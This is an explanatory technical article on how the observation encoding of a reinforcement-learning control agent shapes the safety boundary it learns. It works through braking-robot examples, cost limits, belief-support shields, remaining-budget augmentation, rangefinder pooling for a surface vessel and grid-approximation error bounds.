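# How observation encoding affects the safety boundaries that control agents learn

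## What is an observation encoding, and what is a safety boundary?

A control agent is a program that operates a machine, such as a wheeled robot, a car or a robot arm, or a simulation of one. An observation encoding is the function that turns the physical situation into the numbers the agent receives. Those numbers may be a distance and a speed, readings from a ring of sensors, the index of a grid cell, or the output of a neural network that processes camera images. The encoding determines which situations the agent can tell apart and how strongly its inputs change as it nears danger.

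A safety boundary is the line past which no action can prevent an accident. An agent that learns from experience forms its own version of this line, called the learned boundary. The agent crashes if the learned boundary is too close to the danger, and stops unnecessarily if it is too far away. Few experiments change only the encoding and then count accidents, so it is hard to tell how much of the error comes from the encoding. Short proofs give part of the answer, and much of the rest is inference from studies with other aims.

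### Reward, cost and a limit on the average

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step the world is in some state s, which includes everything about the physical situation that affects what happens next. The agent picks an action, the state changes, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, π. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, the total reward per episode averaged over many episodes.

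Designers can put safety into the reward by subtracting a penalty for each accident. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced the Safety Gym robot simulations, argue against this. Too small a penalty produces an unsafe agent, too large a one may produce an agent that learns nothing, and no one can work out the right size before running the training. They recommend a separate signal, the cost. Theirs is an indicator cost: 1 during an unsafe event and 0 otherwise. The standard framework for the two signals together is the constrained Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. With reward r and cost c at each step, the problem is to

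maximize E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d,

where E denotes the average over episodes and d is a limit that the designer chooses.

The limit applies to an average, so an agent can exceed it in some episodes and still meet it overall. Ray and colleagues ran episodes of 1,000 steps with d = 25. An agent meets this limit if it spends 25 steps of every episode in a forbidden area. It also meets the limit if it stays out of the area in 39 episodes out of 40 and spends all of the fortieth inside it.

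Requiring that the agent never enter an unsafe state is a different problem. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) sorts the common formulations into those that constrain an expected value and those that must hold with probability 1. The second kind usually gives more safety but less reward. The survey also states that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. Limiting that expected number to d = 0.01 would therefore allow accidents in at most one episode in a hundred. A limit of 25 guarantees nothing about the probability, which cannot exceed 1 anyway. Only d = 0 requires that the agent never enter an unsafe state.

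### A robot, a wall and a braking distance

Suppose a robot drives straight at a wall at speed v, and its brakes can slow it by at most a = 2 m/s². Its minimum stopping distance is v²/(2a), which is 0.25 m at 1 m/s and 1 m at 2 m/s. The state is the pair (x, v), where x is the distance to the wall.

If the robot is half a metre from the wall and moving towards it at 1 m/s, it can stop with a quarter of a metre to spare. At 2 m/s it will hit the wall whatever it does, even though it hasn't touched anything yet and the indicator cost is still 0.

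This is why the unsafe set and the viable set need separate names. The unsafe set contains only the collision states. The viable set contains the states from which some sequence of actions avoids every unsafe event, which here are all the pairs with x ≥ v²/4. Its edge, the curve x = v²/4, is the safety boundary. In the states between that curve and the wall, the agent has not yet collided but can no longer avoid it. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) calls such states unviable and uses the control theorists' term "viability kernel" for the viable set. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) illustrates the idea with a toy spaceship that has five numbered states. In states 1 to 3 the ship can stay up forever, in state 4 it is still flying but can no longer avoid a crash, and in state 5 it has crashed.

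*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) works through the same braking problem for a car that can slow by 10 m/s². It distinguishes the viable set from the region in which a particular policy stays safe, which can be much smaller. For example, a policy that never uses more than half of our robot's maximum braking force needs twice the distance to stop, so at 1 m/s its safe region starts at 0.5 m. In the paper's training runs, the policy's safe region was small after 10 iterations and close to that of an optimal controller after 10,000.

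The braking task also shows that a limit on average cost can miss individual violations. In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) trained policies with four established methods that constrain expected cost and tested each from the same 15 starting states. Three of the four broke the physical stopping condition from at least one state. The average limit may not be the only cause, since the methods also differ in how they update the policy. However, Hao and colleagues also point out that as violations become rarer, the agent has less signal for learning to avoid the remaining ones.

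### The learned boundary is a contour line

Write φ for the encoding, so that φ(s) is what the agent receives in state s. The agent's action is then π(φ(s)). Many safe-learning systems add a safety critic C, a learned function that predicts future cost, and the critic too reads only the encoding: its output is C(φ(s)). The system treats a state as dangerous when this prediction exceeds some threshold k. The learned boundary is therefore the set of states where

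C(φ(s)) = k.

This is a level set, like a contour line on a map. An agent without a critic also has a learned boundary, such as the contour along which π(φ(s)) switches from cruising to hard braking.

Behaviour can be a misleading guide to where the safety boundary lies. Yang and colleagues compared planners under two safety rules that, with the right settings, both place the edge of the safe region at the true boundary. One rule required only that the next state be inside the boundary, and the car kept its speed until it reached the boundary. The other also limited how fast the remaining margin could shrink, and the car began to brake earlier. Early braking may therefore be caution that the training rule required, rather than a sign of an error in the boundary.

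A learned boundary can come close to the true one. Hao and colleagues prove that their risk function, computed exactly, is zero on precisely the states from which a given policy never violates the constraint. They train a smooth approximation that never reaches zero, so they set the boundary at a small positive value. In the braking task, this learned boundary followed the true stopping curve over most of the plane and deviated mainly where the agent had explored little. The agent received distance and speed in full, so these errors came from training rather than from the encoding.

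An encoding can lose the information that distinguishes two states. If φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), the two states are merged, and C(φ(s₁)) = C(φ(s₂)) for every possible C. The region that the agent treats as safe therefore has to consist of whole groups of merged states. A safety filter checks each proposed action before the robot carries it out. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, state that if an action is safe in one merged state and unsafe in another, any filter that reads only the encoding is wrong about at least one of them. Training the filter longer or using a larger network cannot fix this.

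On the robot this is easy to draw. Suppose φ passes on the distance and drops the speed. Each group then contains every speed at a given distance, so the only boundaries the agent can represent have the form "x = some constant", while the true boundary is a curve. If the robot never exceeds 2 m/s, the smallest constant that prevents every crash is 1 m. A robot moving at 1 m/s then brakes at 1 m and comes to rest 0.75 m short of the wall. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, give the general form: a safety score that reads only the encoding can promise no more than the worst case among the merged states. With no cap on the robot's speed, the worst case is unbounded and no distance is safe. (All this assumes an agent without memory. Two successive distance readings reveal the speed, and an encoding that includes both merges fewer states.)

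*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* demonstrates this effect in a task where a ball is pushed through a simulated maze with a block in the way. The researchers made 600 pairs of scenes with the same ball and the same push, moving only the block, so that the push was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. One encoder came from a world model, a network that learns to predict how its own encoded inputs will change. Its encodings of the two scenes were almost identical, although the camera images showed the block. The filter that used them treated both scenes the same way in every pair, refusing both in 484 pairs and accepting both in 116. A separate encoder, trained with safety labels on the same images, supported a filter that judged 86% of the pairs correctly, so the first encoder had lost information that was present in the images. A better encoder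 can fix that kind of loss, but it can't recover a quantity that the sensors never registered.

Merging causes problems only when a group includes situations from both sides of the safety boundary. For example, an encoding could have a single bit that is 1 if the robot can still stop and 0 if it cannot. This encoding merges nearly everything but reproduces the safety boundary exactly, although it would be useless for parking.

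When the true safety boundary can be computed, researchers can measure how much error an encoding adds. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) solved for the exact safety function of a simplified car with a three-dimensional state, using a grid. They then used the same tools to train one critic on the true state and another on a learned encoding, and measured how often each agreed with the exact solution about which states were safe. They attribute any extra error in the second critic to the learned world model. This is close to a controlled test of the encoding, but the world model also contains learned dynamics, which could contribute to the error.

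### Continuity, Lipschitz constants and contrast

Two states can have different observations and still be hard to tell apart. Describing this takes a little vocabulary about how fast functions change.

A function is continuous if its output changes as little as one likes whenever the change in its input is small enough. The Lipschitz constant puts a number on this. It is the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it, or in symbols the smallest L with

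|f(p) − f(q)| ≤ L · |p − q| for all p and q.

The robot's braking distance at speed v is v²/4, which has slope v/2. Between 0 and 2 m/s the slope is at most 1, so the Lipschitz constant is 1, which means each extra 1 m/s adds at most 1 m of braking distance. If the speed has no upper limit, the slope grows without bound and the function has no Lipschitz constant.

The Lipschitz constant of C(φ(s)) is at most that of C times that of φ. This matters at the boundary, where the critic's output has to change quickly. At 1 m/s, for example, the robot can stop from 0.30 m but not from 0.20 m. Suppose the critic should output 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. If φ passes on the distance in metres, the observation changes by 0.1 between the two states, so the critic needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 10. If φ first divides the distance by a sensor range of 10 m, the observation changes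 by only 0.01, and the critic needs a constant of at least 100.

Contrast is how much the observation changes per unit of movement across the safety boundary. It is 1 per metre for the first of these encodings and 0.1 per metre for the second. Both carry the same information, so a critic that could represent any function would do equally well with either. But a trained network learns some functions more easily than others, so low contrast may reduce its accuracy, by an amount that has to be measured experimentally.

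A sensor whose readings flatten out at close range is harder to deal with than division by 10, which is simple to undo. If the reading hardly changes below 0.5 m, the robot can easily tell safe distances from unsafe ones at 2 m/s, where the boundary is at 1 m. At 1 m/s the boundary is at 0.25 m, and the readings on either side of it are almost the same. A designer who tested the robot only at 2 m/s would miss the problem.

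### How an encoding can fail

The simplest way an encoding can fail is by omitting information that safety depends on, as the distance-only encoding omits speed. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) showed this with a physical robot arm that had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before the wax overheated. A safety filter given colour and infrared images lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials. With colour images alone, it failed in 85% of trials because the wax's colour is not a reliable sign of its temperature.

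An encoding can also include the right quantity but divide it into bins. Suppose the robot observes its exact speed, but only which half-metre interval its distance falls in. At 2 m/s this loses nothing, because the safety boundary at 1 m falls on an edge between bins. At 1 m/s the boundary is at 0.25 m, in the middle of the first bin. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian prove that a filter with one decision per bin can refuse every unsafe case only by also refusing the safe cases in the same bin, so the robot has to brake at 0.5 m, twice the distance it needs. Computing a shield (a rule that removes unsafe actions from the agent's choices) on such a grid involves the same trade-off.

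Low contrast, the third failure, merges nothing. The observation changes too little at the boundary for the agent to learn a sharp response there.

Finally, an encoding can jump, so that an arbitrarily small change of state changes the observation by a fixed amount. For example, a compass heading in degrees drops from almost 360 to 0 as the robot turns through north, which is why Ray and colleagues encoded angles by their sine and cosine. A jump helps the agent if it coincides with the safety boundary, as with the single-bit encoding. A jump anywhere else separates nearby states that require the same action, so the agent has to learn that action separately on each side.

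An encoding can have several of these faults at once. For example, a binned distance has zero contrast inside each bin and a jump at every edge. Narrower bins merge fewer states from opposite sides of the boundary, but they add edges.

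## Can an agent respect a limit that its observations do not show?

An agent can respect a limit that its observations do not show if the states that the encoding merges have a safe action in common. For example, a robot that cannot sense its speed will never hit a wall if it always brakes as though it were moving at top speed. But if a robot cannot sense which side an obstacle is on, there may be no action that is safe in both cases.

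### One action for all merged states

Take a set K of states, none of them unsafe, and an agent without memory, which picks its action from the current observation alone. The agent can keep the world inside K forever, from any starting point in K, exactly when this condition holds:

for every observation o, some single action leads from every state in K with φ(s) = o to a state in K.

To prove this, first suppose the condition holds, and let the policy choose one such action for each observation. A world that starts in K is then in K after one step and, by induction, after every later step. Conversely, suppose some policy π keeps the world in K. It takes the same action π(o) in every state in K with observation o, and that action keeps each of those states in K, so π(o) is the common action that the condition requires.

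When outcomes are random, "leads to a state in K" must mean that every possible next state is in K. Randomizing doesn't help an agent that chooses from a finite list of actions, because every action it picks with positive probability must be safe in all the merged states, and it could pick any one of those actions every time instead.

A policy has an easier task here than a safety filter, because it needs only one action that is safe in all the merged states, while a filter has to judge whatever action a planner proposes. Mootz and colleagues study filters that depend on such an action, because after refusing a proposal the filters switch to a backup policy that acts on the robot's observations. They call a state recoverable if the backup policy avoids failure from there for a fixed number of steps and ends in a region where it can stay safe forever. They prove that one step of the backup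 policy leads from any recoverable state to another recoverable state. The recoverable states therefore meet the condition above, with the backup policy's action as the common action, though they may be only part of the viable set.

### When caution is enough

The earlier robot approaches a wall at up to 2 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s² and observes only its distance. Let K be its viable set, the states with x ≥ v²/4, where x is distance and v is speed. At a distance of 0.5 m, K contains every speed up to 1.41 m/s. Only full braking prevents a crash at 1.41 m/s, and it is also safe at every lower speed, so full braking is a common safe action. At any distance below 1 m, it is the only common safe action. The robot can therefore stay safe from any state in K without observing its speed.

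This makes a slow robot stop too early. At 1 m/s it still stops 0.75 m from the wall, but at 0.2 m/s it stops 0.99 m away. The robot stops further from the wall the more slowly it approaches, so it can never dock.

Mootz and colleagues measure this loss by the overlap, which is the share of safe cases that a filter must refuse if it is to accept no unsafe ones. In a hypothetical log, all distances from 0 to 2 m and all speeds from 0 to 2 m/s are equally common, and a filter decides from the distance alone whether the robot may hold its speed for another instant. Two thirds of the cases within 1 m of the wall are safe, but the filter has to refuse them all because it cannot distinguish them from the unsafe ones by distance. It therefore refuses 40% of the safe cases in the log.

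A designer can reduce how cautious the agent must be by choosing a smaller K. If a mechanical governor limits the robot to 1 m/s, the robot needs at most 0.25 m to stop from any of the merged states, so it can wait until it has only that distance left before braking.

Even when the condition holds and a cautious policy exists, training may not find it. A critic trained to predict average cost averages over the merged states, weighted by how often each occurs, but safety depends on the worst of them. If one robot in fifty at a given distance is moving too fast to stop, the critic's prediction there is about 0.02, and a threshold of 0.1 lets all fifty continue.

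A model can greatly underestimate a risk when its observations don't show the fact that determines it. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, a robot arm had to tilt an opaque bottle, either empty or full of rice, without spilling any. The researchers trained a world model on 650 recorded motions, half of them with an empty bottle. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the model that had only camera images predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also received readings from a touch sensor on the arm's finger made this mistake once.

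The camera showed spills once they had happened. A simple classifier detected them from the encoded images with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe cases) of 98.8%. So the observation revealed the unsafe set but not the safety boundary. Keeping the bottle upright was safe whether it was full or empty, but the predicted risk did little to steer a controller toward doing so.

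### When no cautious action exists

Suppose a post stands in the robot's path, in either the left or the right half of a corridor, and the encoding includes only the distance to it. The robot is moving at 2 m/s and the post is half a metre away, so it is too late to stop. The robot can still avoid the post by swerving to the other side, so both states are viable. But they have no safe action in common, because braking fails in both and each swerve fails in one.

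Choosing a direction at random does not make the robot safe. If it swerves left with probability p, it crashes with probability p when the post is on the left and 1 − p when the post is on the right, and at least one of these probabilities is one half or more.

The robot has to act earlier. Braking is still safe in both states at 1 m, so a robot at full speed has to brake there, and K has to exclude every state in which the post is closer than the stopping distance. A robot that could see the post's position would steer around it.

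With full information, an agent that can keep K₁ safe and can keep K₂ safe can also keep their union safe, so there is a single largest safe set, the viable set. This can fail when the agent's observations merge states. In this case, one policy handles every late encounter with a post on the left and another handles every one with a post on the right, but no memoryless policy handles both. An agent with merged states may therefore have several incompatible safe sets, none of which contains the others, and no single best boundary to learn.

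### What memory can recover

An agent with memory can choose its action from everything it has observed and done so far. What matters then is which states are consistent with that whole history. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, call this set the belief support, B. After an action a and a new observation z, the agent updates it to

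B′ = all states that have a possible transition from some state in B under a, and in which z is a possible observation.

The update requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. The common-action condition now applies to belief supports instead of observations. Each support must have an action that leads, whatever the agent observes next, to a support that also has such an action. Carr and colleagues compute a shield that permits only these actions.

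One of the test worlds is a grid with four possible starting cells and five dead zones that the agent can enter but never leave. All ordinary cells look the same, so a memoryless agent has to follow one rule in all of them, which makes navigation hopeless. An agent that tracks its belief support can use its own moves to work out which cells it might be in. Because the agent sometimes moves two cells instead of one, the support usually contains several cells, and the shield has to allow for all of them.

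The calculation takes a lot of computation because a world with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 possible belief supports, more than a million for n = 20. Carr and colleagues split the world into parts and compute a shield for each. They report that this handles environments a hundred times larger than other methods of the same kind could.

In the braking task, two distance readings reveal the speed only if they are accurate. Suppose each reading may be off by 5 cm, and the distance falls from 1.30 m to 1.20 m in a tenth of a second. The estimated speed is 1 m/s, but it could be off by 1 m/s in either direction, so the robot could be doing anything from standing still to moving at full speed. Taking the readings a full second apart would cut the error to 0.1 m/s, but by then the robot would have travelled a metre. Until its past readings determine the speed, the robot has to use an action that is safe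 at every speed still possible.

The agent's own actions can supply the missing information. If the robot edges left and its distance to the post then falls faster than it would have done straight ahead, the post is on the left. This works only if the robot tries it while it can still stop. But sometimes the history contains no clue. For example, earlier camera images of an opaque bottle don't show whether it is full, however many there are, unless something in them depended on its contents.

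### Making a cumulative limit visible

A limit on total cost creates another hidden quantity, the cost accumulated so far. Two robots can be in the same physical state, with the same position and speed, while one has 20 units of its cost budget left and the other has none. Only the first may take a shortcut through a forbidden area.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget z to the observation. It starts at the limit d and falls by the cost of each step:

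z₀ = d, zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − cₜ.

(The general version also divides by a discount factor, which the experiments set to 1.) Once z drops below zero, a fixed penalty of size n replaces the normal reward at every step. The rest of the learning algorithm stays the same.

The paper proves that if the penalty is infinite, an optimal policy that avoids it is also the best policy among those that stay within the budget with probability 1. Training needs a finite penalty n, for which the paper proves only that the optimal values approach those of the infinite case as n grows. In practice, n can also be too large. In a double-pendulum balancing task, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of trajectories with unusually high cost, but some returned at values of 10,000 and more. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems.

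They also removed the budget from the observation and kept the penalty, which comes close to a controlled test of a single input. In the double-pendulum task, the agent used much less of its budget and did much worse at the task. It could not tell how much budget it had left, so it behaved as if there were little, like the robot that always brakes for 2 m/s. In a second task, swinging up a single pendulum, removing the budget made little difference. Every test started from nearly the same position, so the remaining budget at any given moment was about the same in every trajectory, and the agent did not need to observe it.

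Because the budget is an input, a user can change it after training. Policies trained with a budget of 60 and then given 40 or 80 performed about as well as policies trained with those budgets, except that some trajectories exceeded the budget. Training with random budgets between 5 and 100 improved compliance.

The remaining budget, z, shows how much cost the agent has already incurred, not how close it is to incurring more. In the pendulum tasks, the cost depends on how far the pendulum has moved into a forbidden range of angles, so z falls gradually and acts as a warning. With an indicator cost and a limit of zero, z stays at 0 until the first accident and is negative afterwards, so a robot that is already too close to the wall to stop still has its full budget. Adding z to the distance-only encoding would not reveal the robot's speed.

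In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) compared Sauté RL with three other safe-learning methods on four tasks. On two Safety Gym tasks with a cost limit of 10, Sauté RL had the lowest cost rate, by a narrow margin. On a task where a robot hand must turn a pen without dropping it, it had about 9,100 failures during training, against 5,750 to 6,670 for the others. On a driving task with a limit of 1, its total cost was about 10,170, against 2,470 to 2,970 for the others. Mani and colleagues suggest that the remaining budget, which Sauté RL adds to the agent's observations, carried no information in the pen and driving tasks because it did not change until a violation occurred. They did not test this explanation separately, although adding a learned estimate of the number of steps to the next unsafe event cut the pen failures to about 6,320.

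The totals also count accidents during training, which Sootla and colleagues say their method does not address. A follow-up, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), tries to reduce these accidents by varying the starting budget during training. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) reports that this made exploration safer in experiments.

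### From 225 beams to 25 numbers

An encoder can also hide a limit that the sensors do measure. Meyer, Robinson and colleagues (2019), in *Taming an autonomous surface vehicle for path following and collision avoidance*, trained a simulated vessel to follow a path through a field of round, stationary obstacles. The vessel is 4 m wide and has a top speed of 2 m/s. Its 225 rangefinder beams cover 240 degrees and reach 150 m. The researchers doubted that a network could learn to steer from so many inputs, so they grouped the beams into 25 sectors of nine and reduced each sector to one number.

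They considered three ways to do this. Minimum pooling takes the shortest of the nine readings and maximum pooling the longest. Feasibility pooling, their own method, estimates how far the vessel could travel in the sector given its width:

1. Sort the nine readings from nearest to farthest, and start with the nearest, x.
2. Work out the spacing between neighbouring beams at that distance. It is 0.0187x, because the beams are 0.0187 radians apart.
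3. Sweep across the sector and add up the width of each unbroken run of beams that reach beyond x, counting half a spacing for the edge next to a blocked beam.
4. If any run is wider than the vessel, the vessel can get past x, so repeat from step 2 with the next reading. Otherwise output x.

The table applies the three rules to some simple cases with the vessel's actual settings. A clear beam reads 150 m.

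| What the nine beams meet | Minimum | Maximum | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A post at 10 m in the middle beam, the rest clear | 10 m | 150 m | 10 m |
| A post at 50 m in the middle beam, the rest clear | 50 m | 150 m | 150 m |
| Obstacles at 50 m in the outer three beams on each side, the middle three clear | 50 m | 150 m | 50 m |

In the second case, the opening beside the post is about 4.2 m wide, just enough for the vessel. In the third, it is about 3.3 m, which is too narrow.

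Minimum pooling gives the agent the same observation for the post at 50 m as for a solid wall at 50 m. The agent can stay safe by turning away in both cases, but it gives up passages it could have used. Maximum pooling makes all three cases look like an empty sector, even though entering the sector is safe in only some of them. Feasibility pooling separates the passable case from the impassable ones, which is the distinction the agent needs to decide whether to enter.

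The method becomes more cautious at close range. Within about 24 m, a whole sector is narrower than the vessel, so a single blocked beam closes it and the output matches that of minimum pooling. At top speed, the vessel covers that distance in 12 seconds. The method can also miss a usable opening that straddles two sectors. At 50 m, six clear beams span about 5.6 m, but if three fall in each sector, the algorithm rejects both halves as too narrow.

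Feasibility pooling takes more computation than the other two methods because its running time grows with the square of the number of beams per sector, while theirs grows linearly. Meyer and colleagues found the extra time negligible compared with the time needed to simulate the beams. They also added random noise to the readings, with a standard deviation between 1 and 30 m, and measured how far each method's output moved from its noise-free value. Feasibility pooling was slightly more stable than the other two, though this test did not measure collisions.

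The agent was trained only with feasibility pooling, so we can't tell from this experiment how many collisions each pooling method would cause. Training lasted 1,157 episodes, or more than four million time steps. The reward balanced path following against obstacle avoidance using a weight λ that changed from episode to episode. The researchers included λ in the observation so that the agent could adapt to it. In 100 test episodes per setting, the agent reached the goal 87% of the time with all the weight on path following and 84% of the time with nine tenths of the weight on it. With almost all the weight on avoidance, it reached the goal every time, but its average distance from the path rose from 22 m to between 67 and 81 m. The encoding was the same throughout, so all of these differences come from the reward weight.

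Meyer, Rasheed and colleagues (2020) added moving ships in a follow-up, *COLREG-Compliant Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Surface Vehicle Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They first gave the agent the raw readings of all its beams, but training stalled at a poor level. Using fewer beams also failed, at every number they tried, which they attribute to the gaps between beams. They then returned to feasibility pooling, this time with narrower sectors at the front of the vessel.

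Pooled distances do not reveal motion, so a stationary ship and an approaching one can look the same. Memory should let an agent tell them apart, just as it reveals the robot's speed in the braking task. Meyer and colleagues tried a standard recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, but it did not learn to avoid collisions even when all the obstacles were stationary. The 2019 agent had learned that task from current readings alone, so the problem was probably training rather than missing information. They note that the view rotates whenever the vessel turns, which makes a sequence of readings harder to interpret. They describe the work as initial experimentation, give no figures, and still think a recurrent agent might work.

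They instead gave the agent the missing quantity directly, adding the velocity of the nearest moving obstacle in each sector. These velocities are easy to get in a simulator, but a real ship would have to estimate them from its sensors. Larsen, Heiberg and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning*, kept this design and gave a second reason for it. Feasibility pooling can output the full sensor range for a sector that contains an obstacle, as with the post at 50 m. The velocities let the agent detect such an obstacle if the obstacle is moving, but they are zero for both a stationary obstacle and an empty sector.

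## What happens to the boundary when states are divided into bins?

Binning can move the learned boundary in either direction. An agent that prepares for the worst state in each bin brakes too early, while an agent that relies on the average over the bin may brake too late. Narrower bins reduce both errors, but the number of bins grows quickly with the number of measurements.

The braking robot described earlier observes its exact speed but only the half-metre bin its distance falls in. At 1.6 m/s it needs 0.64 m to stop, so the bin from 0.5 to 1.0 m contains both states in which it can safely keep coasting and states in which it is already too late to stop in time. The robot can't tell these states apart. To be safe, it has to brake as soon as it enters the bin, 0.36 m earlier than necessary.

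In this case, braking early delays the robot by only 0.03 seconds compared with a robot that observes its exact distance. Once the robot has slowed to 1.41 m/s, it can stop within 0.5 m, so it can release the brakes, coast to the 0.5 m mark and brake fully from there, coming to rest at the wall. The bin next to the wall causes more trouble because it includes states in which the robot is almost touching the wall, so a robot that brakes too early there can't creep forward afterwards. A designer limited to a few bins should therefore make the ones nearest the wall the narrowest.

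### Averaging the cost over a cell

When an agent has several binned measurements, each combination of bins is a cell. Suppose a hazard fills one fifth of a cell. With an indicator cost, a model that averages over the cell assigns a cost of 0.2 to the whole cell. A critic trained on binned observations averages in a similar way.

This average can hide a violation. If the limit is 0.5 per episode and the fastest route spends one step in this cell, the model predicts a cost of 0.2, so the route appears to meet the limit. But if the route runs through the hazard, the true cost is 1 per episode, twice the limit. If the route misses the hazard, the true cost is zero and the prediction is 0.2 too high. Averaging is as strict as assuming the worst state only when the limit is zero, because the agent must then avoid every cell with a positive average.

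Saldi (2018), in *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, proved that averaging still leads to good policies when the costs are continuous and the cells are small enough. The construction has three steps:

1. Choose a finite set of grid points so that every state is close to at least one of them. A function called a quantizer maps each state to its nearest grid point, and the states that share a grid point form a cell.
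2. Choose a weighting ν over the states in each cell, such as a uniform one. The cost of action a in cell i is then the weighted average cᵢ(a) = ∫ c(s, a) νᵢ(ds), taken over the cell. Average the reward and the transition probabilities in the same way.
3. Solve the constrained problem for this finite model. In the real system, treat every state in a cell as the finite model treats its grid point.

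Saldi's limits apply to either the discounted cost, which gives later steps less weight, or the long-run average cost. The theorems assume that the sets of states and actions are closed and bounded, that the costs are continuous, and that at least one policy has a cost strictly below the limit. Since costs are never negative, the limit cannot be zero.

The first result for discounted costs also requires the distribution of next states to change continuously with the state and action. Under these conditions, the best value in the finite model converges to the best value in the real system as the cells shrink. This convergence alone doesn't produce a safe policy, because a policy that just meets the limit in the averaged model may slightly exceed it in the real system.

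Saldi's remedy is to solve the finite model with a stricter limit, d − ε instead of d. For any tolerance κ, there are an ε and a grid for which the resulting policy meets the true limit d and comes within κ of the best possible value. This result needs a stronger kind of continuity, in which nearby states lead to nearly the same probabilities for every set of next states. Random disturbances with a continuous density can provide this. The braking robot without noise does not satisfy it, because two nearby states lead with certainty to two different next states, however close they are. Only the first result can therefore apply to the noiseless robot.

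### How many cells a smaller error takes

If the costs and the transitions are Lipschitz as well as continuous, Saldi can also say how quickly the error falls. With n cells in D dimensions, the difference between the best values in the finite model and the real system is at most

Y · (1/n)^(1/D),

where Y is a constant that depends on the problem. The factor (1/n)^(1/D) comes from the spacing between grid points. Halving the spacing takes 2^D times as many cells, which is 4 times as many for the braking robot's two dimensions and 64 times as many for six. Cutting the error bound to a tenth in four dimensions takes 10,000 times as many cells.

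The constant Y grows with the Lipschitz constants of the costs. It also grows when even the safest policies stay only just below the limit, so a barely achievable limit needs a finer grid. One version of the bound requires the discount factor times the Lipschitz constant of the transitions to be less than 1. Otherwise, small differences between states can grow faster than discounting shrinks their effect. For example, when the braking robot coasts for a tenth of a second, the difference between two of its states can grow by about 5% (with distance in metres and speed in metres per second), so the discount factor would have to be below about 0.95.

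Placing the cells more cleverly doesn't improve the rate in general. *On the Asymptotic Optimality of Finite Approximations to Markov Decision Processes* (Saldi, Yüksel and Linder, 2015) shows this with a problem that has no safety constraint. The agent's penalty at each step is the distance between its action and the current state, so the perfect policy copies the state and has zero penalty. A policy with n cells can take at most n different actions. Noise spreads the state over a D-dimensional region, so the policy's average penalty per step is at least a positive constant times (1/n)^(1/D).

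Unlike that example, which requires precision everywhere, a safety boundary requires it only in nearby states. When the braking robot is far from the wall, it can coast regardless of its exact distance, so one large bin would be enough there.

### What changes with an indicator cost

An indicator cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the hazard, so it is not continuous and Saldi's theorems do not cover it. Fine grids may still work with indicator costs, because averaging gets the cost wrong only in cells that the hazard's edge crosses, and these cells fill less of the space as the grid becomes finer. If random disturbances spread the robot's next position widely enough, the robot will land in these cells less and less often, and the error in the expected cost should vanish.

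Without disturbances, nothing keeps the robot out of the strip. Optimization may even lead it there, because a cell with an average cost of 0.2 is treated as low-cost even if the robot always crosses it through the hazard. A finer grid makes the strip thinner, but the robot can still travel along it.

A designer can restore continuity by replacing the indicator with a ramp. Suppose the cost rises linearly from 0 at a distance of 10 cm from the hazard to 1 at its edge, and stays at 1 inside. The ramp is never lower than the indicator, so any policy that meets the limit on the ramp cost also meets it on the indicator cost. The drawbacks are some extra caution near the hazard and a Lipschitz constant of 10 per metre. Halving the ramp's width doubles this constant. If the constant dominates the error bound, keeping the same bound then takes 2^D times as many cells.

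All these results concern a limit on average cost. A guarantee that the agent never enters an unsafe state needs a different calculation.

### How a grid can guarantee safety

A grid can provide such a guarantee if the calculation considers every state in a cell instead of the average. The standard procedure computes a shield:

1. Remove every cell that contains an unsafe state.
2. For each remaining cell and each action, find all the cells that the system could be in one step later, starting from any state in the cell.
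3. Remove every cell in which each action could lead to a removed cell.
4. Repeat step 3 until it removes nothing more.

The procedure must end because there are finitely many cells. Every remaining cell has at least one action that is certain to lead to a remaining cell. The remaining cells therefore meet the common-safe-action condition, and an agent that starts in one of them can stay safe forever.

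The procedure errs only towards caution, but the error can be large. Suppose the braking robot acts ten times a second, so full braking reduces its speed by 0.2 m/s at each step. The grid has distance bins of 0.5 m and speed bins of 0.5 m/s, with a separate bin for standing still. If the robot brakes at 0.9 m/s, it slows to 0.7 m/s, which is in the same speed bin. At the next step, the calculation again considers every speed in that bin, including 0.9 m/s. On the grid, the robot can therefore keep braking without leaving its speed bin, and get one distance bin closer to the wall at each step until it crashes. This can happen from any distance, so the procedure removes every cell in which the robot is moving.

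Speed bins of 0.2 m/s prevent the endless loop, because each braking step then takes the robot into the next lower bin. But a robot at 2 m/s needs ten steps to stop, and the calculation includes a possible crossing into the next distance bin at each step. The required distance is therefore ten bins, or 5 m, although the robot can stop in 1 m. With distance bins of 0.1 m, the required distance is 1.5 m.

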